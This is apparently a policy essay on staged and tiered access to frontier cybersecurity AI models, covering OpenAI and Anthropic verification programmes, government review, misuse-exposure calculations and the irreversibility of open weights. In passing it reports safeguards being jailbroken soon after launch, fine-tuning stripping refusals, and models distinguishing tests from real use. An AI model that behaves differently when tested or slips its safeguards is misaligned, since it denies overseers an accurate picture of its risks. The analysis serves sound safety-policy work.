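Blue removed the outside systems that screen requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, but this made almost no difference here because the model's refusal training still blocked nearly everything. To get past these refusals, OpenAI trained a different model. Anthropic did not do this for Mythos.

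OpenAI chose these requests to test work that Blue is not meant to cover, so the low figure for Blue does not mean that its users get a weak model. In a separate test of turning a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a full exploit, GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber, Red's specialised model, under the standard limit on the number of steps.

Blue now has less effect on the newest models. According to OpenAI, it reduces refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol keep their standard safeguards unless the customer has Red. On GPT-6 Astra, Blue users get fewer refusals only if their organisation also has Red approval. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that GPT-6 Astra was the first OpenAI model to reach the company's "critical" risk level for cybersecurity. At launch, the public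 version would review and patch code but would not write demonstration exploits. OpenAI planned to relax some limits later for Daybreak users, so access to the relaxed safeguards depends on timing as well as tier.

OpenAI has also staged access within its highest tier. Its *GPT‑6 Cyber*, from 5 November, introduces a model trained to find exploitable flaws while staying within the scope a researcher sets. Shao (2026) reports in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model* that only a small number of approved customers get the model at first. Other organisations with Red access can use GPT-5.6-Cyber but need separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber.

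### OpenAI's checks and continuing limits

An individual applying for Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and register a physical security key. OpenAI also disables password sign-in on these accounts, so a thief cannot get in with a stolen password. Individuals who already had access had to meet these requirements by 1 October 2026 to keep it. Individuals cannot apply for Red, although OpenAI has made some exceptions.

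For companies, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a business identity check through the verification company Persona, followed by OpenAI's own review. Buying a large contract does not guarantee approval. After approval, an administrator has to turn Daybreak on for particular employees or projects. In the Codex app, OpenAI's coding tool, users must also switch it on before making a request, so their other work stays under the standard safeguards.

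Red customers must use single sign-on, which makes employees log in through one system that their company controls. By default, API requests to GPT-6 Cyber must also come from network addresses on an approved list. This would block a thief who copied an API key and tried to use it from home, but it might not block someone who had broken into the customer's own network.

Approved users still face restrictions. In May, OpenAI said it would continue to block vetted defenders from activities such as stealing credentials, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems. Daybreak users may test only systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and may not resell their access or build it into a product for customers. OpenAI relies partly on users' legal attestations to enforce such limits.

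Daybreak approval does not include zero data retention, which customers must arrange separately. Customers who use zero data retention with GPT-6 Cyber in an API project must also set up what OpenAI calls Private Safety Processing. OpenAI had warned in April that its more permissive models might come with limits on uses it could not see, especially through other companies' platforms.

### Anthropic's verification programmes

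Anthropic's counterpart to Daybreak is the Cyber Verification Program. It originally had a single level, which relaxed the safeguards on some Opus and Sonnet models. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company replaced that level in October 2026 with three tiers, all of which include Mythos.

Defense Access covers work such as responding to intrusions, analysing malware and confirming that a suspected flaw is real. Both individuals and organisations can apply, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. An independent bug hunter with a paid plan can therefore get access to Mythos, which Anthropic had limited to about 40 organisations six months earlier.

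Red Team Access adds penetration testing and exploit development, for up to 75 people in an organisation whose security team does this work. Anthropic aims to decide on applications within two weeks, but high demand has slowed reviews. The engineer who wants proof that a flaw in her employer's web server is exploitable is close to the boundary between this tier and Defense Access, which includes validating a vulnerability but not developing an exploit.

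Specialized Access allows up to 25 people to carry out authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic expects most defenders of critical infrastructure to need only Defense Access, so running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company. An applicant must show that it has authority to test such systems and explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access. Anthropic reviews each application with the US government.

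Anthropic asks for more evidence at the higher tiers. For Defense Access, an individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A testing firm that wants Red Team Access can qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A smaller firm without such proof needs all of the following:

- a business registration at least one year old
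- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certifications in offensive security
- a client reference or a redacted work document from the past 12 months

Organisations must also attest to their own security. For Red Team Access, this includes background checks, company-controlled devices and limits on outgoing network traffic. Anthropic relies on the customer's word for much of this, but it can enforce some conditions itself. In its developer console, Red Team Access works only with API keys turned off. If an organisation exceeds its 75 seats, all its workspaces lose this access until it is back within the limit.

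Defense Access has no default limit on users, and on Anthropic's Team plans it applies to everyone in the organisation. A company could therefore give employees who never do security work access with relaxed safeguards. Companies on Enterprise plans can limit access to particular roles. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will require phishing-resistant logins for this tier and stop allowing long-lived API keys.

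At every tier, Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference, physical damage, mass destruction of data and denial-of-service attacks, which overwhelm a system so that others can't use it. It also prohibits any request that states a malicious intent, though most criminals will not reveal their intent.

The cyber programme leaves the biology safeguards on. Life scientists can apply for advanced capabilities through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program, which also provides access to Mythos 5.2. A laboratory that wanted to use Mythos to design proteins and to attack its own network would presumably need approval from both programmes.

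Anthropic requires participants in the cyber programme to accept data retention, which is 30 days by default on Mythos models. Customers that already have an exemption can keep zero data retention for internal work. Anthropic has designed automated monitoring for other customers that need zero data retention, but it is not yet generally available. Oversight requirements already limit where Anthropic can offer the programme. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that hosts AI models, does not yet support human review of automated warnings, so only customers with a data retention exemption can use the programme there.

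Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. It may also remove a company that uses its access to serve clients without approval. Rejected applicants can keep using Anthropic's public models and may reapply after seven days.

### Giving customers the output but not the model

Anthropic argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when users have direct access to a model, because they can try to steer it towards harm. Users who receive only a patch or a security alert have much less opportunity to do this.

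With Claude Security, an Enterprise customer selects a code repository for Mythos to scan. Each finding comes with confidence and severity ratings and a suggested fix, and a person must approve every patch before the customer can apply it. To work on a fix interactively, customers use the models their organisation already has, so the scan does not give them access to Mythos elsewhere. Anthropic is also working with security companies to run Mythos inside their products in a similar way.

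A restricted interface makes it much harder to get Mythos to write an exploit, but the flaws it finds can still help an attacker. Anthropic intends Claude Security for code that the customer owns. However, many companies build their software from the same open-source components, so a report of an unpatched flaw in one component could help someone attack other companies that use it. The attacker would still have to write the exploit or get it from another model.

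The Cyber Verification Program applies the same principle to security firms that serve clients. With separate approval, a firm's staff can use Claude for a client's security work, as long as the client receives only finished results that the staff have reviewed. A firm with Defense Access can also apply to sell a product that uses Claude, if customers cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products whose users can prompt the model. OpenAI does not allow customer-facing use under ordinary Daybreak approval and refers firms to a separate partner programme.

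### Government review and the launch of GPT-5.6

Governments can also run a staged release. On 2 June 2026, a week before Fable's launch, President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to give the government early access to their most advanced models for a security review. Participation is voluntary, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* reports that the White House postponed a May signing ceremony over concerns that the original order would hurt American competitiveness. The final version cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

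The order left the details to a later framework for "covered frontier models", the term used in Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The Center for American Progress describes these as general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced ones available today. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that the plan would leave out some open models.

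The administration finalised the framework in August but did not publish it, as CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models it covered and who had access to the framework. A developer that has not seen the framework would struggle to plan a release around it.

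OpenAI released GPT-5.6 before the framework was ready, and only to selected partners. The release came on 26 June, the same day the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group. *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns* (McNeal, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* says that the preview was limited at the government's request and that the company had told the government which partners were taking part. Altman's reported words imply that officials could reject a customer, but the public statement could mean only that they received a list of partners.

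OpenAI agreed to the request but hoped to release the model more widely within weeks. It said this sort of government process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from defenders and other users. OpenAI had reason to worry about what might happen if it refused, because the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Fable two weeks earlier.

The customer-by-customer approval that Altman described would go further than the review in the June order, in which officials test a model before its release. Officials who also approved customers would take over part of what OpenAI and Anthropic do in their own access programmes. Conner's title describes the system that has developed since June as "de facto" licensing, even though the order makes participation voluntary.

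### The programmes compared

| Programme | Form of access | Who can get in | What they get | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daybreak Blue | Tiered | Individuals and organisations | Fewer refusals on some general models, for defensive work | OpenAI |
| Daybreak Red | Tiered, with GPT-6 Cyber also staged | Organisations, with some exceptions | Cyber models, and fewer refusals on the newest general models | OpenAI |
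| Project Glasswing | Staged | Organisations that secure critical software or infrastructure | Early access to Mythos | Anthropic, now in collaboration with the US government |
| Defense Access | Tiered | Individuals and organisations | Fewer blocks on defensive work, including on Mythos | Anthropic |
| Red Team Access | Tiered | Organisations, up to 75 people each | Penetration testing and exploit development | Anthropic |
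| Specialized Access | Tiered | Organisations, up to 25 people each | Authorised attacks on critical systems | Anthropic, in collaboration with the US government |
| Life Sciences Verification Program | Tiered | Vetted life scientists | Advanced biology capabilities | Anthropic |
| Claude Security | By function | Enterprise customers | Findings and suggested patches from Mythos | The customer's administrator |
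| GPT-5.6 preview | Staged | A small group of partners | The model before its public release | OpenAI, with the government approving or being told of each partner |

In April 2026, OpenAI offered cyber access to far more people than Anthropic did, but the gap has since narrowed. A vetted individual can now get relaxed safeguards on Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's strongest model for cybersecurity, but would usually have to join an organisation with Daybreak Red to get relaxed safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra. This difference doesn't show which company's lowest tier permits more hacking, because each company draws its own line between defensive and offensive work, and OpenAI's completion rates cover only its own models.

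## The case for graduated access and its design principles

Under programmes like Daybreak and Project Glasswing, developers turn away customers and keep useful tools from people who would use them well. The argument for accepting these costs has four premises:

1. Some harms appear only when people use a model.
2. Giving the model to a small group first limits those harms.
3. The early users can include defenders, who repair weaknesses before attackers get similar tools.
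4. The developer can use what it learns at one step to change the next.

If all four are true, a developer should hand out a dangerous capability in steps, even when it believes its safeguards are ready.

### Harms that testing misses

A few hundred testers can't reproduce everything that millions of people will ask for. Anthropic and outside testers spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, but Amazon's researchers reported a way past them two days after it. Anthropic also relied on ordinary users to learn which harmless requests its classifiers were catching.

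However, some of the worst harms of 2026 came before any release. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) points out that developers were still testing the models behind the summer's attacks on Hugging Face and government websites. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) likewise calls for safeguards on risky internal uses of advanced models. Staged access that begins with the first customer starts too late to prevent these harms. A developer could also stage its own tests by gradually increasing the number of systems the model can reach.

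### How much misuse a small stage prevents

Suppose one user in 100,000 is a serious misuser, and the developer takes ten days to detect and stop misuse. A release to 10 million users lets in 100 misusers for ten days each, or 1,000 misuser-days. A stage of 100,000 users lets in one misuser on average, or 10 misuser-days. In general:

expected exposure = number of users × share who are misusers × days until detection

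A developer can therefore reduce exposure tenfold either by admitting a tenth as many users or by detecting misuse ten times as fast.

On these invented rates, a stage of 100,000 users has a 37% chance of containing no misusers. In that case nothing goes wrong, the developer releases the model to everyone, and about 99 misusers get their ten days, even though the small stage looked a hundred times safer than a full release.

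The table compares four plans. The comparison holds if the developer closes the weakness for everyone as soon as it detects one misuser, and if each stage lasts long enough for the developer to do so.

| Release plan | Expected misuser-days |
|---|---|
| All 10 million users at once | 1,000 |
| 200 users, then everyone | about 998 |
| 100,000 users, then everyone | about 374 |
| 100,000 users, then 1 million, then everyone | about 43 |

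The middle stage helps so much because a group of 1 million almost certainly contains a misuser. A group of 200 has about a 1 in 500 chance of containing one, and vetting should reduce that chance. The developer therefore learns almost nothing about rare misuse from a small vetted stage.

A statistical rule of thumb is that if something has not happened in n independent cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 in n, at 95% confidence. If a stage with 100,000 users passes without serious misuse, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, which would mean 300 misusers among 10 million users. If the stage had only 200 users, the rate could be as high as 1.5%.

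Even these limits are optimistic, because they assume that the developer notices everyone who misuses the model and that early users resemble later ones. Members of a private forum used Mythos Preview without permission for the first two weeks of Glasswing. Anthropic seems to have learned of this from outside the company, so it probably noticed nothing wrong during those two weeks.

The calculation also counts days of misuse without weighting them by the damage they could do. One person who gets effective help with a biological weapon could do more harm than a thousand who get help with fraud. If a single success would be catastrophic, an expected exposure of 10 misuser-days may still be far too much.

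### What defenders did with their head start

If releasing a model first to a small group of vetted users reveals so little about misuse, the main justification for doing so must be the repairs those users make, and Project Glasswing is the best test of that justification so far.

Finding flaws turned out to be easy. Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing*, an update from 22 May 2026, that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

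Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which often depends on volunteer maintainers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and publishes running totals on a dashboard. Openwall (2026), a site that hosts security mailing lists, preserves some of the May figures, and Anthropic (2026) gives the November ones:

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
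|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Claude models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

A candidate is a possible flaw that may still be unchecked. By November, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates and judged 94.2% to be real flaws. Anthropic says this human review sets the pace of the whole process. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) described the company in October as still "bottlenecked" at this step.

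The maintainers' time is also limited. In May, serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. After a maintainer releases a patch, users still have to install it.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower total of 217 fixes, only 15 of them since September. Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) explains that 217 is the number of entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the figure of 629 includes every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied to Anthropic. The larger figure is the better measure of repairs. Neither figure includes flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own software, so the public record understates what defenders gained, and nobody outside the project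 can tell by how much.

One maintainer's experience supports VulnCheck's complaint that Glasswing burdens maintainers, though VulnCheck sells data about software flaws and so has a reason to criticise a rival source. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He found that 19 of the 34 he had examined described no vulnerability and six described minor ones. Anthropic's 94.2% figure covers only findings that outside firms had reviewed. The company has sent thousands of others to maintainers unchecked, often because the maintainers asked for everything.

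VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic, and it doubts that the flaws are much use to attackers. That may be right, but a successful head start for defenders would produce the same low number, because they would have fixed the flaws first.

Early access probably does the most good when it goes to people who can change the code themselves. In the three weeks before the May update, Claude Security customers patched more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model that anyone could buy. That was over twenty times the number of open-source patches Anthropic then knew of. The two groups of flaws may differ in severity, but Anthropic offers a plausible explanation for the gap, which is that these companies were fixing their own code and didn't have to persuade a volunteer to do it.

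The head start was also short. Anthropic announced Glasswing on 7 April. AISI then tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found its hacking ability similar to that of Claude Mythos, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. On 30 April, Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. Defenders therefore had about three weeks before a comparable model was public, while the software industry's usual deadline for fixing a newly reported flaw is 90 days.

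GPT-5.5 had safeguards, but AISI got past them in the cyber domain in six hours. Mythos Preview also kept some advantage, since a later version was the first model to complete both of AISI's simulated attacks. The head start may have lasted months over ordinary criminals but only weeks over a determined attacker.

### Whether developers act on what they learn

A stage of access is useful only if its results can change the developer's plans. After launching Fable, Anthropic replaced the model's biology classifier, which had blocked many harmless questions. A developer would find it harder to delay a launch that customers and investors expect.

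In its May update, Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a public release of a model like Mythos. It launched Fable 18 days later. The decision may have been sound, because Anthropic had assigned many more people to the safeguards and government testers later judged them very strong. But the update had not specified what test the safeguards would have to pass, so an outsider could not tell whether Anthropic had based the decision on new evidence or on a launch schedule.

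### Eight design principles

The weak points in the argument suggest design principles for a programme, some of which already appear in official documents. The European Union has a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to meet their obligations under the EU's AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that the code is voluntary and that the European Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026.

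The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code for the most advanced models, lists staged access as a possible safety measure. Its examples are "limiting API access to vetted users, gradually expanding access based on post-market monitoring" and withholding the weights at first. Developers can choose other measures from the list, so the code supports staging but doesn't require it.

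In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI also commits not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" capability level until the company has sufficiently reduced the associated risks.

| Principle | Basis |
|---|---|
| Take reversible steps first | European Commission, which suggests vetted API access before published weights |
| Match the size of each step to the speed of detection | Inference from the exposure calculation; the European Commission suggests only that monitoring should guide expansion |
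| Give each user the least capability the work needs | Anthropic, which gives some customers patches instead of direct access to Mythos |
| Fix the conditions for advance and retreat beforehand | European Commission and OpenAI, in part |
| Test the safeguards again at each step | European Commission |
| Make withdrawal as selective as access | Mostly inference, from the Fable shutdown; the European Commission mentions restricting a model as well as withdrawing it |
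| Let access expire | Inference |
| Offer an appeal | Inference |

Reversible steps should come first because the developer knows least at the start. It can close an API account the day it discovers a mistake, but it can't recall published weights.

The exposure formula gives a rough limit on the size of a step. Suppose a developer will accept 10 misuser-days and one user in 100,000 is a misuser. The developer can then admit 1 million people if detection takes one day, 100,000 if it takes ten days, and only about 5,600 if it takes six months. The developer also has to wait at least as long as detection takes before the next step, or it will admit more people before it has learned anything from the first group.

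Staged access is better suited to hacking than to biology, because a stolen database or a crashed network is usually discovered sooner than a weapons project in a private laboratory, which might show no sign for months. For biology, a developer has to rely more on vetting and on tests before release.

The least capability the security engineer needs depends on her task. If she only needs to repair her server's code, a scanning product is enough. A thief who steals her login to that product gets no ready-made exploits from it. If she has to prove that a flaw is exploitable, she needs more capability, but she still doesn't need the biology safeguards lifted.

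Developers should set the conditions for widening or narrowing access before a stage begins, because narrowing it becomes harder with every customer who depends on the model. A developer might decide to widen access only if outside testers fail to find a universal jailbreak in 200 hours, and to narrow it if a severe jailbreak stays unfixed for a week. Those numbers are invented, but outsiders could check whether such conditions had been met. The code asks developers to define measurable levels of risk and to describe the foreseeable conditions under which their case for a model's safety would no longer hold. OpenAI's commitment is less precise, since its leadership decides what counts as sufficient.

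Passing a test at one stage may be weak evidence that a safeguard will hold at the next. If a jailbreak takes two days to develop, probably none of 200 vetted engineers will attempt it, but one of 10 million users might. The code lists user access as one possible trigger for new evaluations. Under the code, a developer should also finish a new assessment before putting on the market any deliberate change that materially undermines the earlier case for safety.

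Developers have to design for selective withdrawal from the start. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Fable and Mythos, Anthropic could not separate them from other users, so it shut out everyone. A developer that can switch off one tier, one subject or one customer can act on weaker evidence, because a false alarm does less harm. If its only option is to turn off a service that hospitals rely on, it will probably wait for proof while misuse continues.

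Access should expire because users who qualified when they were approved may later stop qualifying. Suppose 10% of vetted users leave security work each year and keep their accounts. After three years, about 27% of the original accounts belong to people who no longer need them. With yearly renewal, the figure never rises much above 10%. Some existing rules come close to this, such as OpenAI's requirement that individuals meet new identity checks by October 2026 or lose their access. However, a hospital's access could expire in the middle of an attack, so developers should send warnings and allow a grace period.

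Vetting sometimes admits impostors and sometimes rejects legitimate defenders, who need a way to appeal because they cannot otherwise correct the mistake. Anthropic lets rejected applicants apply again after seven days, which helps someone who forgot a document but not someone whose work the reviewer misunderstood. Someone other than the original reviewer should decide the appeal. Detailed reasons for a refusal would also teach impostors what to change, but the developer could tell applicants which requirement they failed to meet without revealing how it checks.

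### Who chooses the early users

When a release stage is small, somebody has to decide who gets access first. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. Deciding who got access gave AI companies influence over which security firms could offer the best tools, and the AI companies also profit from the models they ration. A firm with early access may win customers from a rival that is just as good at security.

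Letting a government choose who gets access creates other problems. O'Brien reports that about 20 customers had approval to use GPT-5.6 Sol in June, and that OpenAI had not named any of them. OpenAI accepted government approval of its customers only as a temporary step and publicly opposed making it permanent. The company has a commercial reason to want fewer restrictions, but officials who approve customers one at a time, with no published standard, could reward allies or punish critics without outsiders being able to show it. Officials know things that developers don't, for example about foreign intelligence services, so they could warn a developer about particular applicants without approving every customer.

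The best answer to both worries is to publish the criteria and admit everyone who meets them. According to TechInformed, OpenAI argued in an April plan for giving access to a wide range of vetted defenders, including smaller infrastructure providers, instead of a short list of approved organisations. Anthropic moved in the same direction with its October tiers.

When thousands of applicants meet the published criteria but the developer can safely admit only 40, it could rank them by how many people depend on the software they maintain and how quickly they can repair it. Large companies would still do well, but so would a volunteer who maintains a widely used encryption library.

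### Those who have to wait

Smaller defenders and poorer countries are likely to get access late in any staged release. Even the expanded Glasswing leaves out most countries, going by the number the Cloud Security Alliance gives. Checks on business registration, professional certificates and client references also favour firms in places where such documents are common.

Chen (2026) observes in *Access to Generative AI* that access to a new technology often begins as a privilege and becomes a right once people can no longer participate fully in society without it. A clinic without a strong model may reach that point quickly if hackers everywhere have one.

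Some benefits reach people who never get access to the model. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. Maintainers have fixed the flaw, and the update protects anyone who installs it, in any country. In August, Anthropic announced $35 million in credits for securing open-source software.

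Shared repairs, however, don't fix a clinic's own booking system or a badly configured firewall, so the clinic also needs access of its own. A scanner that returns only flaws and patches would carry less risk than direct access, so a developer could offer it to small organisations early and cheaply. Anthropic offered its version first to Enterprise customers, who are the most likely to have other help.

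Staging also delays access for everyone else. Suppose each stage lasts ten days in the plan with two stages before full release. About 900,000 people wait ten days and 9 million wait twenty, a total of 189 million user-days of waiting. The plan prevents about 957 misuser-days compared with an immediate release. Staging is therefore worthwhile if one day of serious misuse does more harm than about 200,000 days of earlier access do good.

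Delaying access seems justifiable for help with working exploits. One day of help could let a criminal shut down a hospital, while most of the people waiting would never have asked for an exploit and can use an older model in the meantime. The same delay would be hard to justify for help with spreadsheets. This favours staging only the dangerous capability and releasing the rest, as Anthropic tried to do with Fable.

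The balance differs again for defenders who are waiting for the dangerous capability itself. In open-source software, people were already finding flaws faster than maintainers could fix them, so wider access to Mythos in April would mostly have lengthened the backlog. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts still saw repair as the bottleneck in October. But a company with its own programmers could have started patching at once, so each week it waited for access left its flaws open longer.

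Anthropic's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* now commits the company to trying to agree on a pace the maintainer can sustain before it sends a project large numbers of findings, except for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. This policy stages the release of findings instead of access to the model, and it should matter more as access widens.

### When rivals catch up

A critic could reply that none of this planning matters if a competitor releases a similar model three weeks later. The developer that waited loses customers, its vetted users lose their advantage, and attackers get the capability anyway.

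This is a good reason to expect little from one company's restrictions, but some rivals weaken those restrictions more than others. GPT-5.5 reached the public with safeguards, so an attacker still had to defeat them or avoid detection. Other competitors were much further behind. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% in a joint UK and US assessment in July, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models. Open-weight models as a group trail closed ones in hacking by six to seven months, according to *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry).

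A temporary limit can be valuable if defenders use the time well, because a repaired flaw stays repaired after the limit ends. Developers should therefore plan each stage around the date when they expect a comparable model without effective safeguards to be available. With six months, defenders could fix flaws in widely used software and get the patches installed, but if they had only three weeks, they would have to start with the few systems whose failure would do the most damage.

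## Why open-weight release cannot be undone

When the US government restricted Fable in June 2026, Anthropic shut out every user the same evening. It could not have done so if it had published the model's weights at launch.

A developer that keeps a model closed can still release its weights later, but it cannot take them back once they are released. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with the Chinese developer Z.ai, which publishes the weights of its GLM models and so has an interest in rules that allow such releases.

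### What a developer gives up

| Control | With a hosted model | After publication |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The developer can switch the model off for everyone | It can delete its own files but not other people's copies |
| Forced updates | Every user gets a repair at once | Users get a repair only if they choose to install it |
| Monitoring | The developer can log requests and search them for misuse | It sees nothing that happens on other people's machines |
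| Revoking a user's access | It can close an account | There is no account to close |
| Safeguards outside the weights | Classifiers check requests and answers | Classifiers help only if the person running the model also runs them |

Honest users are also affected when a developer can't force updates. Suppose a hundred companies build products on a published model, and a researcher then finds that a certain kind of input makes it reveal private data. The developer can publish a corrected version, but each company has to notice it, test it and install it. Tse and colleagues warn that a flaw in a popular model can make many products fail together. Users can also accidentally weaken a model's refusals by fine-tuning it on harmless data.

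Permanence also benefits users, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), because no provider can change or withdraw a model they already hold. A hospital that relied on Fable lost it on 12 June, but would have kept an open model running on its own computers.

Published weights stay the same, but the danger they pose can change. It falls as defenders repair the flaws the model can find, and rises if somebody writes better tools for the model or fine-tunes it for attacks.

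### What still works after publication

A developer can release a better successor with stronger built-in safeguards, and most users will probably move to it. But a criminal who is satisfied with the old model has no reason to switch.

Websites that distribute models, such as Hugging Face and ModelScope, can remove dangerous variants or check who is downloading them. Tse and colleagues see these sites and the companies that build on open models as the main places left for such checks. But people who upload modified versions often leave out the original restrictions on use. Many users also rent an open model from a hosting company instead of running it themselves, and the company can monitor them if it wants to.

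Licences influence companies that care about being sued, but they do much less to stop anyone else. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited this. Developers can also hide identifying marks in the weights. These may help investigators trace a modified copy, but a skilled user can remove them.

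The most dependable measures work no matter which model an attacker uses. A patched server resists an exploit whether it came from an open model or from Mythos. Companies that synthesize DNA can screen every order for dangerous sequences, whatever software the customer used to design them.

The skill and expensive hardware needed to run or fine-tune the largest models also give some protection, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk at the frontier to come mainly from well-resourced attackers. But they point out that once one capable team has stripped a model's safeguards and published the result, people with far less skill can download it.

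### The argument for waiting

The argument against publishing a frontier model immediately has five premises:

1. A developer cannot take back published weights.
2. On the day of release, it does not know whether the model is too dangerous to publish.
3. It can learn more about this by waiting, or by hosting the model first.
4. It can still publish later, at a modest cost in delay.
5. Publishing a dangerous model would do far more harm than delaying a safe one.

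If these are true, the developer should keep control of the weights until it has learned more.

The first premise is hard to dispute, and there is good evidence for the second. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Zhang also reports that Anthropic, after extensive testing of Claude Opus 4.6, could not confidently rule out that the model would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Bengio and colleagues write that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a test may miss a dangerous ability.

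The third premise is weaker. By hosting a model, a developer can see how people misuse it through an interface, but not what they could do by altering its weights. A small group of vetted users may also reveal nothing about rare misuse. Delaying release is justified only if the developer uses the time to run tests that could change its decision, or if defenders use it to fix weaknesses.

Economists studied this type of decision long before AI. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. They showed that when more information is coming, preserving the area has extra value because it can still be developed later. This holds even for a decision-maker who is not averse to risk. The same year, Claude Henry similarly showed that a planner who replaces uncertain outcomes with their averages will choose the irreversible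 option too often.

Option value is the extra value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Holding back a model's weights has option value, though how much depends on the numbers.

### A worked example

Suppose a model is safe with 90% probability. A safe model is worth 10 points to society if people can use it now, and 8 if they get it later. A dangerous model costs 60 points if its weights are public, but only 6 if the developer hosts it, discovers the danger and withdraws it. The developer has three choices:

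- **Open now:** 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 60 = 3
- **Wait, learn whether the model is safe, and publish only if it is:** 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.2
- **Host now, and withdraw the model if it proves dangerous:** 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 6 = 8.4

Hosting the model has the highest expected value and releasing the weights now has the lowest, even though the model is probably safe. The one-in-ten chance of losing 60 points cancels two thirds of the expected benefit of releasing the weights.

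If the developer learned nothing by waiting, it would face the same risk later for a smaller benefit. The expected value of waiting would then be 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 60 = 1.2, which is lower than the value of opening now. Learning raises the value of waiting to 7.2, and the 6-point difference is the option value.

The benefit of hosting a model first also depends on the developer learning from it. A developer that hosted the model, noticed nothing and then published it anyway would get at most 3 points, the same as if it had published the model immediately.

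The order changes again if an equivalent model is already public. Attackers can use that one, so the new release adds no harm:

| Choice | Basic example | Neither waiting nor hosting teaches anything | An equivalent model is already public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host now | 8.4 | 3 | 9 |
| Wait | 7.2 | 1.2 | 7.2 |
| Open now | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The last column assumes that the new model still brings its full benefit, which overstates the benefit if people already have something equivalent. If the existing model supplied nine tenths of both the benefit and the harm, every number in the basic example would be a tenth as large and the ranking of the options would stay the same. The existing model strengthens the case for opening the new one now only if it already supplies a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. That could happen if, for example, hospitals avoided the existing model because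 they did not trust its maker, but attackers used it anyway.

Waiting can be better than opening a model now even if it would not reveal every dangerous model. If it reveals a fraction q of them, waiting is worth 1.2 + 6q, which is more than opening now is worth when q exceeds 30%. If waiting would reveal all of them, opening immediately is better only if the developer is more than about 97% sure that its model is safe.

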